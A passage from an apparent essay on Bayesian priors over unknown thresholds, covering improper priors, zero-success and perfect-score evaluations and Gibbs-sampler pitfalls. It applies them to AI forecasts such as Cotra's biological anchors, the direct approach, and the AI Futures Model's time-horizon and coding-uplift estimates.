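The Haldane prior is uniform over the log odds, which run from minus to plus infinity, so it is improper at both ends. A failure removes the infinite weight near p = 1, but the infinite weight near p = 0 remains until there is a success. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* gives the posterior after x successes in n attempts as Beta(x, n − x), which is improper when x is zero. An evaluator who sees no successes in 100 attempts and applies the formula for the mean without checking that the posterior is proper gets zero, and might report that the model can't do the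 task.

Doctors often use the rule of three, which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the probability of an event after n trials without one. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with this rule. The disagreement is larger with less data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calculates that after ten trials without an event, the upper limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the value between 0 and 1 chosen for a = b. It concludes that none of these priors is really uninformative here. Before any data, they all give a 50% chance that p is above one half, which is absurd for a rare event.

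Winkler and his co-authors recommend using prior knowledge. Suppose a drug that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and 167 patients have taken a new drug without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new drug's risk. If one expects the new drug to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%, the same data give an upper limit of 0.11%.

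They also show that using a cautious upper limit for an error rate can make a decision less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was just under 2%. The mean of their own posterior gave 5.3%, because a lower false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be correct. An AI developer whose monitoring system has never raised a false alarm could make the same mistake at its first alarm, by assuming a high false-alarm rate to be safe and so finding the alarm easier to dismiss.

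For a dangerous capability, the evaluator's prior should include the possibility that the model can't do the task at all. If she gives p = 0 a probability of one half and spreads the other half uniformly, 100 failures raise the probability that the model can't do the task to 99%. The mean of p is then about 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of the 0.98% that a uniform prior alone would give on the same data. This result applies only to attempts made in the same way, since a better prompt or more tools might raise p.

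*Don't Pass@k* (2025) ranks language models by their success on a set of questions. It uses a uniform prior by default, and compares this with priors built from up to 16 trials per question of each model's earlier version. In simulations, the priors from earlier versions gave more accurate rankings when the updated models had only a few trials. As trials of the updated models accumulated, the priors built from the most earlier data gave less accurate rankings than the uniform prior.

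Borrowing results from an older model is riskier in a safety test. If the old model failed the task 100 times and the new one has failed it ten times, pooling the results under a uniform prior gives a mean success rate of 0.9%, compared with 8.3% from the new model's results alone. But developers build the new model to be more capable, so the old failures may no longer apply. An evaluator who uses the old failures should give them less weight than new ones and check how the estimate changes with that weight.

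### A model that passes every test

A perfect score causes the same problem at the other end of the scale. Suppose a model has ability θ, and its chance of passing an item of difficulty d is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−d))). As θ grows, the chance of passing every item approaches 1 and stays there. A flat prior on θ therefore has an infinite total above the hardest item, and adding more items of the same difficulty changes nothing. Only a failure gives the estimate an upper limit. (Estimates of time horizon reach the same ceiling when a system completes nearly every task in the suite.)

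With a proper prior, we can estimate a threshold that testing has not reached, but above the hardest item the estimate comes from the prior. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rated the demands of about 19,500 benchmark items on a scale from 0 to 5 and used them to estimate eight broad abilities of six AI systems. Their prior for the logarithm of each ability is a bell curve with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, chosen to cover the range of the items without strongly favouring any part of it. No item reached level 5 for any ability, and few reached level 4. The six systems failed many items, and those failures helped limit the estimates of their abilities.

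Suppose that a model passes everything up to level 4 and that this shows only that its log ability is above 4. With a prior mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the estimate (the posterior mean) is 4.4. If the standard deviation is 1.6, the estimate is 5.0, and if it is 8, the estimate is 10. The estimate rises without limit as the prior gets vaguer. *Convergence analysis of the Gibbs sampler for Bayesian general linear mixed models* (Román and Hobert, 2012) notes that statisticians with little prior information often set a proper prior's parameters to extreme values because they think this makes it uninformative. After a perfect score, those extreme values determine the estimate.

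Prunty and her co-authors also found a case where more items would not have helped. In their model, the chance of passing depends on the system's abilities plus a constant, called the intercept. Raising every ability and lowering the intercept by the same amount leaves all predictions unchanged, so the results of a single system can't determine its overall level. When they simulated 20 systems with known abilities, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.12 if each system had its own intercept and 0.98 if all the systems shared one. They simulated the data from the same model they used to analyse it, so this shows that the method can recover the level if the model is right, but it doesn't test whether the model fits real systems. Evaluators need a common reference point to compare overall levels.

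### Comparing theories

An improper prior can work for estimating a parameter but not for comparing theories. Suppose a theory has a free parameter with a flat prior over a range of width R, and the theory fits the data only if the parameter lies in an interval of width Δ. Barnes shows that the probability of the data under the theory is then roughly Δ/R. When we estimate the parameter, the density 1/R appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. When we compare the theory with a rival that doesn't have the parameter, 1/R appears only in the first theory's probability of the data, so it doesn't cancel.

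In Barnes's example, one theory allows a constant to be anything from 0 to 1, and a rival fixes it at exactly 0.5. A measurement of 0.45 ± 0.2 has a probability of about 0.4 under the first theory and 1 under the second, so it favours the second by 2.5 to 1. A more precise measurement of 0.50002 ± 0.00005 favours the second by 10,000 to 1. If the first theory had allowed values up to 1,000, the same two measurements would have favoured the second by 2,500 to 1 and 10 million to 1. With an infinite range, the ratio has no definite value. Adding "and the constant is 0.5 ± 0.00005" after seeing the data doesn't help the first theory, because the amended theory predicts the result perfectly but has a prior probability 10,000 times lower.

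The same applies to theories about T. Suppose one theory predicts that the capability will appear between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, and another predicts only that it will appear somewhere in a range of W orders of magnitude. If it appears in the narrower range, the evidence favours the first theory by W to 1, so the strength of the evidence depends on the choice of W.

"Not yet" evidence has the opposite weakness, because it counts less against a theory that gives T a wider range. If the alternatives are that the capability will never appear and that T lies in a range of W orders of magnitude, three orders of magnitude without success favour "never" by a factor of W/(W − 3). That is 1.21 if W is 17 and 1.03 if W is 100. As W grows, the factor approaches 1, so in the limit failures would not count against the claim that T exists.

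### When software hides an improper posterior

Tak and colleagues' sampling program gave normal-looking output for a model with no valid posterior. *Bayesian Computational Tools* (2013) describes the same danger for Gibbs sampling, which updates one parameter at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the current values of the others. Each of these distributions can be proper even if the joint distribution is not. Román and Hobert note that some improper priors are popular partly because they give each of these distributions a standard form that is easy to sample from.

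A small version of the intercept problem shows how this happens. Suppose we observe only the sum of an ability and an intercept, with a bell-shaped error of standard deviation 1, and give each an unbounded flat prior. For any fixed intercept, the ability follows a bell curve, and vice versa, so the sampler always has a proper distribution to draw from. Its draws of the sum also stay near the observed value. But the ability drifts at random, typically ending up about 14 from its starting point after 100 rounds and 140 after 10,000. Someone who stops after 100 rounds sees a plausible spread of values, but its width depends only on when they stopped.

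The most reliable way to detect the problem is to check mathematically, before sampling, whether the likelihood falls towards zero fast enough to make the total finite in each direction where the prior's weight is infinite. This has already been done for some common models. *Convergence analysis of the block Gibbs sampler* (2017), for example, shows that earlier conditions for a proper posterior often fail in practice in a class of models for pass/fail data, and gives new ones.

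Two further checks can expose a problem, though passing them doesn't prove that the posterior is proper. The first is running the sampler much longer and from distant starting points, since the spread of a valid posterior should settle down. The second is putting explicit limits on the prior and then widening them. If the answer keeps changing as they widen, the limits are determining it. This check also catches limits that nobody chose. For example, many programs can't store a number above about 1.8 × 10^308. If such a program stores T itself, an "unbounded" log-uniform prior could in effect end there, and after a failure at 10^27 FLOP the next order of magnitude would get a chance of 1 in 281.

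## Applying the method to the training compute a milestone needs

Cotra (2020) built the best-known prior over a compute threshold in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She has in mind a single model that could, for example, make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. T is the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. She fixed the year because the compute needed falls as algorithms improve.

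### Six biological anchors

Cotra starts from the human brain because it shows that the necessary abilities are physically possible. She doesn't know which biological quantity is the best guide to T, so she uses six "anchors", builds a distribution around each, and takes a weighted average of the distributions.

| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Median of T (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
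| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same computation per second, but as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
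| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | Higher still | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain does roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, mainly because existing models need much more experience than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. She gives the multiplier a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a long tail towards higher values.

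For the evolution anchor, she estimates that animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. At any moment there were about 10^21 of them, and the average one did about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. The spread is again about five orders of magnitude, but the longer tail is now towards lower values.

The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. They use the formula

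training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Training needs K × P^α stretches of experience of that length, a number that grows with the parameter count P. Cotra centres F on 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P on 3 × 10^14.

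She illustrates the formula with a smaller milestone, a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes that it needs a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with F = 10^11 and P = 3 × 10^9, and a horizon of one hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the result is

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 2020 prices that would have cost about 200 million dollars, which may explain why nobody had done it.

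The horizon H is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to 32 years plausible, a range of nine orders of magnitude. Each of the three anchors gets a log-uniform prior over three of those orders of magnitude. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution developed that ability by selecting over whole generations. The case for a short one is that predicting the next piece of text may teach a model most of what it needs, and that human supervisors can reward early steps that lead to good results later.

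The genome anchor assumes a long horizon but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. Cotra doubts it because, by the same reasoning, the video-game model would have cost only a few million dollars, so somebody would probably have built one.

### Evidence and judgement in Cotra's distribution

The evidence in these estimates includes synapse counts and firing rates, the size of the genome, the age of the first neurons, and measurements of how much data networks of different sizes need. The multipliers that convert biological quantities into training compute are mostly judgement. Cotra writes that she chose the factor of 1,000 for the lifetime anchor "somewhat arbitrarily", and says the same of the boundaries between the horizons.

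One of her examples shows how much such judgements matter. Suppose a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take decades. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the choice between these values of q changes T by a factor of about 150,000.

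The weights are also judgements, and Cotra set some of them by subtraction. She first estimated a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She then gave 35% to the three anchors that need the least compute and 30% to the medium-horizon anchor, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor.

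The last 10% is her probability that T is higher than any anchor predicts. She could accept 25% but sees no good case for 50% or more. Her main evidence is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft. Its training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than animal brains did in one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. She assumes that TAI won't arrive this century if T is above all the anchors, so she doesn't need to say how far above them it is.

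Cotra also updated on the absence of TAI. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero because AlphaStar had reached that level without being transformative. She also reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, by an amount that falls steadily to zero at the top of that range. Nobody had trained models across that range, but AlphaStar had cost only about a million dollars, and she reasoned that companies would have spent much more if they had expected to get a transformative model. Their decision not to is weaker evidence than a failed training run, since they could have been wrong.

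The update removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. Cotra treats this as evidence against the anchors themselves, as Bayes' rule requires. If the lifetime anchor had started with the same weight as an anchor that lost no probability, the odds between them would now be 0.7 to 1, or 41% to 59%.

To see what the anchors add to a simpler prior, we can approximate each anchor by a normal distribution over log₁₀ T, centred on its median in the table, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The overall median is then about 10^35 FLOP. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives roughly the same median for Cotra's distribution.

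A log-uniform prior from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP, with 10% of the probability above that range, has a median of 6 × 10^34. The anchors in between therefore barely change the median. They matter more at the low end, where the probability that T lies between 10^27 and 10^30 is 19% under the log-uniform prior and about 10% under the approximation. This fits the argument in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method's value lies in setting limits.

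### From an upper limit to an even spread

The evolution estimate is a looser limit than the range from 10^27 to 10^41 suggests, because it is a median and half of that anchor's probability lies above it. Cotra counted only computation in nervous systems, and she notes that for early ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their neurons. Evolution may also have been lucky. One success on Earth doesn't show how much computation is typically needed, because nobody is there to make the estimate on planets where evolution never produced researchers. On the other hand, engineers could probably use less computation than evolution did, with smaller populations and clearer tests of intelligence.

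Even if we grant the limit, it is unclear how to spread probability below it. In an online discussion of estimates like Cotra's, one participant defended the log-uniform prior as a reasonable first guess. If a task is possible with 10^43 FLOP and impossible with 10^23, they would start with a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough. They said that finding a slow algorithm often suggests a faster one exists, and that reductions as large as 10^40 to 10^30 operations are routine.

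Their opponent replied that this would give a 20% chance of success within the first four of the twenty orders of magnitude, although a brute-force search like evolution has almost no chance at that scale. Neural networks might succeed there, but they are a different method, and their performance could level off before reaching the goal. The opponent saw no reason for a limit derived from evolution to affect the odds for neural networks.

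Much of this disagreement depends on what T refers to. Cotra uses T to mean the least compute with which any method works, so a proof that evolution works at 10^41 FLOP puts an upper limit on T whatever happens with neural networks. The proof would not limit T if T meant the compute that neural networks need. But the opponent is right about the shape of the distribution, because the limit alone gives no information about how likely a more efficient method is to work at 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP. The 20% comes from treating orders of magnitude alike, plus whatever support the record of faster algorithms provides. Someone could test that support by collecting problems for which the compute needed by brute force is known and checking how much less the best later method needed.

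The defender also accepted that a log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude, isn't always right. If the two limits were 2^(2^10) and 2^(2^100), the median of that prior would be near 2^(2^99), but the defender would guess about 2^(2^50). On a range that wide, they would spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm.

### Asking what a fixed budget could build

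Kokotajlo estimates the upper limit by fixing an amount of compute and asking what people could build with it. Cotra instead chooses a way of producing intelligence and estimates the compute it needs, which can miss ways that need less. Kokotajlo imagines that computers suddenly became a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) faster in 2016. A project the size of AlphaStar would then use 10^35 FLOP. If TAI would probably have appeared by the end of 2020 in this scenario, T is probably below 10^35 FLOP with the methods of that time.

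He describes five projects that such a budget would allow:

- a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 games and then on text and video
- a language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies divide tasks among themselves
- a simulation of evolution, which would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate of the original
- an automated search for engineering designs, tested in very detailed simulations
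- a simulated brain, run for a year at a time, with 100,000 variants in each of 100,000 generations

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that this world would produce TAI, and says he would give 99% if he didn't allow for other people's opinions. He reads Cotra's distribution as giving 50%, and estimates that raising that figure to 80% would bring the median date forward from around 2050 to around 2040.

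His list is a good check on anyone who puts most of their probability above 10^35, because they have to explain why all five projects would fail. If each project had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be 92%. But the projects are not independent. They could fail together, for example because all of them lack some idea that nobody had in 2020, so the fifth project adds much less to the chance of success than the first.

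It is also hard to tell what the argument implies for smaller budgets, which matters because nobody will have 10^35 FLOP soon. The obvious update can be wrong. It removes most of the probability above 10^35 and scales up the rest in proportion, which also raises the chance of success within the next few orders of magnitude. Suppose you flip two fair coins. You score 1 if the first is heads. If the first is tails, you score 2 if the second is heads and 3 if it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin is heads, you can't score 3. Scaling up the rest would give a 67% chance of scoring 1 and a 33% chance of scoring 2, but the right answer is 50% each, because the news also rules out half of the ways to score 1.

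A failed training run doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the odds between the remaining values of T unchanged. Kokotajlo's argument might change them. If a forecaster expects early success only because of some unrelated breakthrough, learning that brute scale works at 10^35 should hardly change her probability of early success. Still, someone who gives 80% to the first 12 orders of magnitude and only 20% to the first six has to put 60% on the next six, and then explain why T is so much more likely to be 11 orders away than 13.

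### Deriving a limit from scaling laws

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) object that Cotra's model has many free variables and makes few predictions that anyone can check along the way. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach, derives a limit from measurements of language models. They assume that a model whose output an expert can't tell from a skilled person's work must be at least as competent as that person. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go very well in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. The compute needed to imitate a skilled person this closely is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed to match that person's competence.

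They start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. A language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens of text, has a loss of about

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss, L − E, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution of human text. It is also the average evidence an ideal judge gains from each token about whether a person or the model wrote the text, measured in the natural log of the odds.

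A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure has to move the log odds by ln 9, or about 2.2. Allowing for the one time in ten when the judge ends up on the wrong side, the average movement towards the truth is 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 1.8. Real judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need s times as many tokens as an ideal judge. The number of tokens a human expert needs is then about

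k ≈ 1.8 × s/(L − E)

The last step is to choose the k that would make a model transformative and find the compute needed to lower L − E enough to reach that k. With Hoffmann's constants and compute split optimally between parameters and data, L − E is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Making k ten times longer therefore takes about 3 million times as much compute.

Barnett and Besiroglu did not measure s and k, but averaged estimates from colleagues at Epoch AI. The middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10 to 289 for s and from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for k. Putting the midpoints of about 53 and 21,000 into the formula gives a T of about 10^35 FLOP. Most of the uncertainty in T comes from the guesses for s and k rather than from the scaling law. If the two quantities are independent, the standard deviation is about seven orders of magnitude, which leaves a 20% chance that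 T exceeds Cotra's evolution estimate and a 7% chance that it is below 10^25 FLOP.

The law might also fail when extended over ten or more orders of magnitude, so Barnett and Besiroglu call the limit soft. Their method has the advantage that experiments could narrow its estimates. To measure s, volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. Researchers could also apply the method to games such as chess and Go and compare the predicted compute with the compute those games actually required.

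The direct approach and Cotra's anchors have nearly the same median, but this agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate. The people who estimated k worked on AI forecasting and may well have known Cotra's result, and a tenfold change in k would have moved the direct approach's answer by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Barnett and Besiroglu also had to update on the absence of TAI. Cutting the distribution at 10^25 FLOP, then the largest run, would make the density jump from zero to its full height. They thought most people would also want to lower the probability just above the cut, so they used a model in which the rate of TAI's arrival rises smoothly with compute. They admit they know of no principled method. Knowing only that a run did not produce TAI justifies just the sharp cut. Lowering the probability above it requires further evidence, such as the fact that no slightly less capable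 models have had large economic effects.

### What later training runs have ruled out

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, draws on Cotra's work in its treatment of AI capabilities. It put the largest training run as of the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 later used about ten times as much, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No model has yet had an economic effect like the one Cotra described, so that much compute was apparently not enough. Measured in raw compute, this adds little to her own update, which had already reduced the probability of all requirements up to 10^27 FLOP.

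Algorithmic progress makes the evidence stronger, because Cotra's T refers to the methods of 2020. *GATE* cites estimates that algorithms for language and vision improve by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Over five years that is a factor of 100, so Grok 4 would count as 5 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. In the bell-curve approximation, a failure at that level rules out about 60% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 20% of the short-horizon anchor's and very little of the others'. It removes about 9% of the total probability and moves the median from 10^35 to about 4 × 10^35 FLOP.

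The size of that adjustment is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double only every two to three years. At that rate, Grok 4 counts as 2 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and its failure removes about 5%. Both rates come from tasks that models could already do and may not hold for a transformative model.

The other two arguments have also been tested only weakly. Progress at the faster rate over the three years since the scaling law appeared would rule out about 15% of the direct approach's original distribution, but Barnett and Besiroglu had already removed roughly half of that. Kokotajlo's claim concerns 10^35 FLOP, and Grok 4 falls more than six orders of magnitude short of that even after the larger adjustment.

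For the planner deciding on the next run, the approximate version of Cotra's prior gives a 3% chance that a fivefold larger run reaches T. If the run takes place a year later and algorithms improve by another 0.4 orders of magnitude, the chance is 5%. Her assumption about algorithms can therefore determine whether the chance reaches a 5% threshold for paying for security measures.

How far algorithmic progress can go also matters. *GATE*'s default limit on computation, based on current chip technology and the heat that Earth could tolerate, is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. At that limit, a training run the size of Cotra's evolution estimate would take 500 years, or 18 days with algorithms 10,000 times more efficient. *GATE*'s range for the maximum efficiency gain, from a factor of 50 to a factor of 10^8, covers both situations.

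Failure to reach an economic milestone is harder to establish than failure to reach a test score, because the economic effects come some time after training. Cotra's definition allows for a model that speeds up research but doesn't change the economy until a couple of years later. A run from 2025 or 2026 could therefore turn out to have reached T, so the update above gives too much weight to its apparent failure.

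Smaller milestones can give evidence sooner. Training a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP under Cotra's formula. The largest runs have used more than that, but they are an imperfect test because developers didn't train those models mainly to learn games. Cotra also noted that GPT-3 could do little that would take a person more than a minute. Models now complete some tasks that take people hours, with far less compute than the medium- and long-horizon anchors require for TAI. That is some reason to move weight towards the short-horizon anchor, which would lower the median of T, whereas the failed runs raise it slightly.

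## Applying the method to thresholds on a capability scale

Cotra's anchors and the direct approach both put the threshold on a scale of training compute. Other forecasters put it on a scale of measured ability, on which testers can track the progress of new models. In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known example, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding. Its scale was originally the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

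According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times or estimates how long human experts take over software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

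### The horizon an automated coder needs

The model's main milestone is the "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster states a distribution over the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs. The model then extrapolates how the horizon grows with effective compute, finds how much effective compute is needed to reach the required horizon, and projects when developers will have that much.

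The forecasters have disagreed widely about the requirement. Lifland's median was 125 years, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo's was three years until April 2026, when he cut it to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the same update, he moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

To see how much such a cut can matter, suppose the 80% horizon is one hour today, effective compute grows steadily, and the next doubling of the horizon takes four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year requirement is 11 doublings away. The table gives the number of months until the horizon reaches each requirement.

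| Each doubling takes | 1 year | 3 years | 125 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 44 | 50 | 72 | Never |
| 10% less than the last | 27 | 29 | 34 | 40 |
| 20% less than the last | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

Cutting the requirement from three years to one saves six months in the first row, two in the second and less than one in the third. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which saves 11 months in the second row with a three-year requirement. The update doesn't separate the effects of his changes, but cutting the requirement probably didn't have the largest effect. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update mentions no cut in his requirement.

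Opus 4.6 entered the forecast twice. Its measured horizon was one of the new points on the trend, and Kokotajlo also cut the requirement because the model impressed him. The cut is double counting if he was impressed only by how far the horizon had risen, but it is legitimate if the model was more useful to programmers than he had expected at that horizon, because that is evidence about how horizon relates to usefulness.

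### When the horizon becomes infinite

In the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland defends the accelerating rows of the table. He expects AI to eventually do essentially every task, of any length, better than the best human. Its success rate would then be close to 100% at every length, so it would never fall to 50% and the horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. He also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, since anyone who can plan and correct mistakes over a century has most of the skills the longer task needs.

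In the model, each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed fraction d of the orders of magnitude of effective compute that the previous one took. If the next doubling takes g orders of magnitude, then infinitely many doublings take

g(1 + d + d² + …) = g/(1 − d)

For d = 0.9 this is 10g, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of compute. Lifland assigns 90% probability to growth of this kind and 10% to exponential or slower growth. In the forecast published with *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, the probabilities were 45% for accelerating growth, 45% for exponential growth and 10% for slower growth.

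The value of d comes mostly from intuition. Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in horizon were relative to each other, without looking at what this implied for d, and then chose the value that best fitted those estimates. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, though he was uneasy about this because his belief in eventual acceleration didn't come from those data. In a January note for METR (2026), a main contributor to the original time horizon paper accepts that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon, but notes that there is little data on d and that changing it can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

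An infinite horizon also creates a new version of the problem of spreading probability evenly over an endless range. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an automated coder needs a horizon above one hour, and gives every further doubling equal probability. The number of doublings is unlimited, so her prior is improper. If she caps the range at 100 doublings and d is 0.9, 78% of her probability falls in the last tenth of the compute needed for an infinite horizon. With a cap of 1,000, 98% does. A prior that looks open-minded about the horizon therefore implies confidence that the automated coder will arrive just before the horizon becomes infinite.

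She could instead spread her probability evenly over the orders of magnitude of compute between the present level and that point. This prior is proper. The chance that the requirement is more than n doublings away is 0.9^n, so the median is about 96 hours and the chance of a requirement above 125 years is 15%. Like the halving prior over T, it has an infinite average, but she can still use the median as a forecast.

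An infinite requirement also needs separate treatment. A training-compute threshold above every finite value would never be reached, but an infinite horizon is reached after 40 months in the table's second row and 20 in the third, and is out of reach only if growth stays exponential. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. A forecaster who agrees should give some probability to no finite horizon being enough, which a prior over finite horizons leaves out.

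### Objections to infinite horizons

A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that AI doesn't need an infinite time horizon to be superhuman. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does ten years of it, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already exceed what any one person could do. The reader also argued that a finite system always has a finite horizon. Chess programs, for example, have kept improving at about the same rate since they overtook people, and their ratings are still finite.

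The forecasters answered with a toy model. Suppose an AI starts a task ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person makes faster progress. The head start is 10 points, and the person gains 2 points an hour. The person catches up after 10 hours if the AI gains 1 point an hour, after 100 hours if it gains 1.9, and after 1,000 hours if it gains 1.99. If the AI's speed rises only slightly more, to 2 points an hour, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

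The reader replied that progress on a task isn't linear, because extra time helps less and less and eventually stops helping. That is probably true, but it doesn't keep the horizon finite. If the AI makes more progress than the person at every length of time, their progress curves never cross, whatever their shapes. METR's own definition depends on the AI's success rate, not on whether a person would do better. The objection is stronger under that definition, because a finite system could beat every human and still fail most 1,000-year tasks.

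*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the comparative definition, under which the horizon is the task length at which humans and AI have equal success rates. This definition gives very unstable figures. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon equal to about 840,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026. The horizon is a poor scale for a prior because, near the point where it becomes infinite, small differences in ability can correspond to huge differences in the horizon.

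The physicist also pointed out that one can always redefine the vertical axis of METR's graph to make the trend a straight line. The test results rank the models, and any relabelling that keeps the order fits them equally well. As with T and log T, a flat prior implies different things under different labels, so a forecaster needs to connect the scale to something else that people can observe, such as how much work a company gets done.

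### Anchors closer to the milestone

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update adds two such connections. The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A value of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 now, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

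5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

Uncertainty about the requirement matters much less here than it did with exponential growth in the horizon. The full model's median requirement is 32, which adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the present uplift matters more. The automated coder would be 44 months away if uplift were now 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, and 13 months away if uplift were 4, the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees.

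That survey is also weak evidence about the growth rate. An earlier Anthropic survey gave 1.25, and a rise to 4 in seven months would mean uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A controlled study would be better, but few people are now willing to work without AI for a comparison, as the host of AXRP, who worked at METR at the time, explained to Lifland.

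The scale for coding uplift also has no upper limit. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that the automated share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it. If AI does its share almost instantly, automating a fraction f of the work speeds up the whole by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 10 at 90% automation and 100 at 99%. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of ability.

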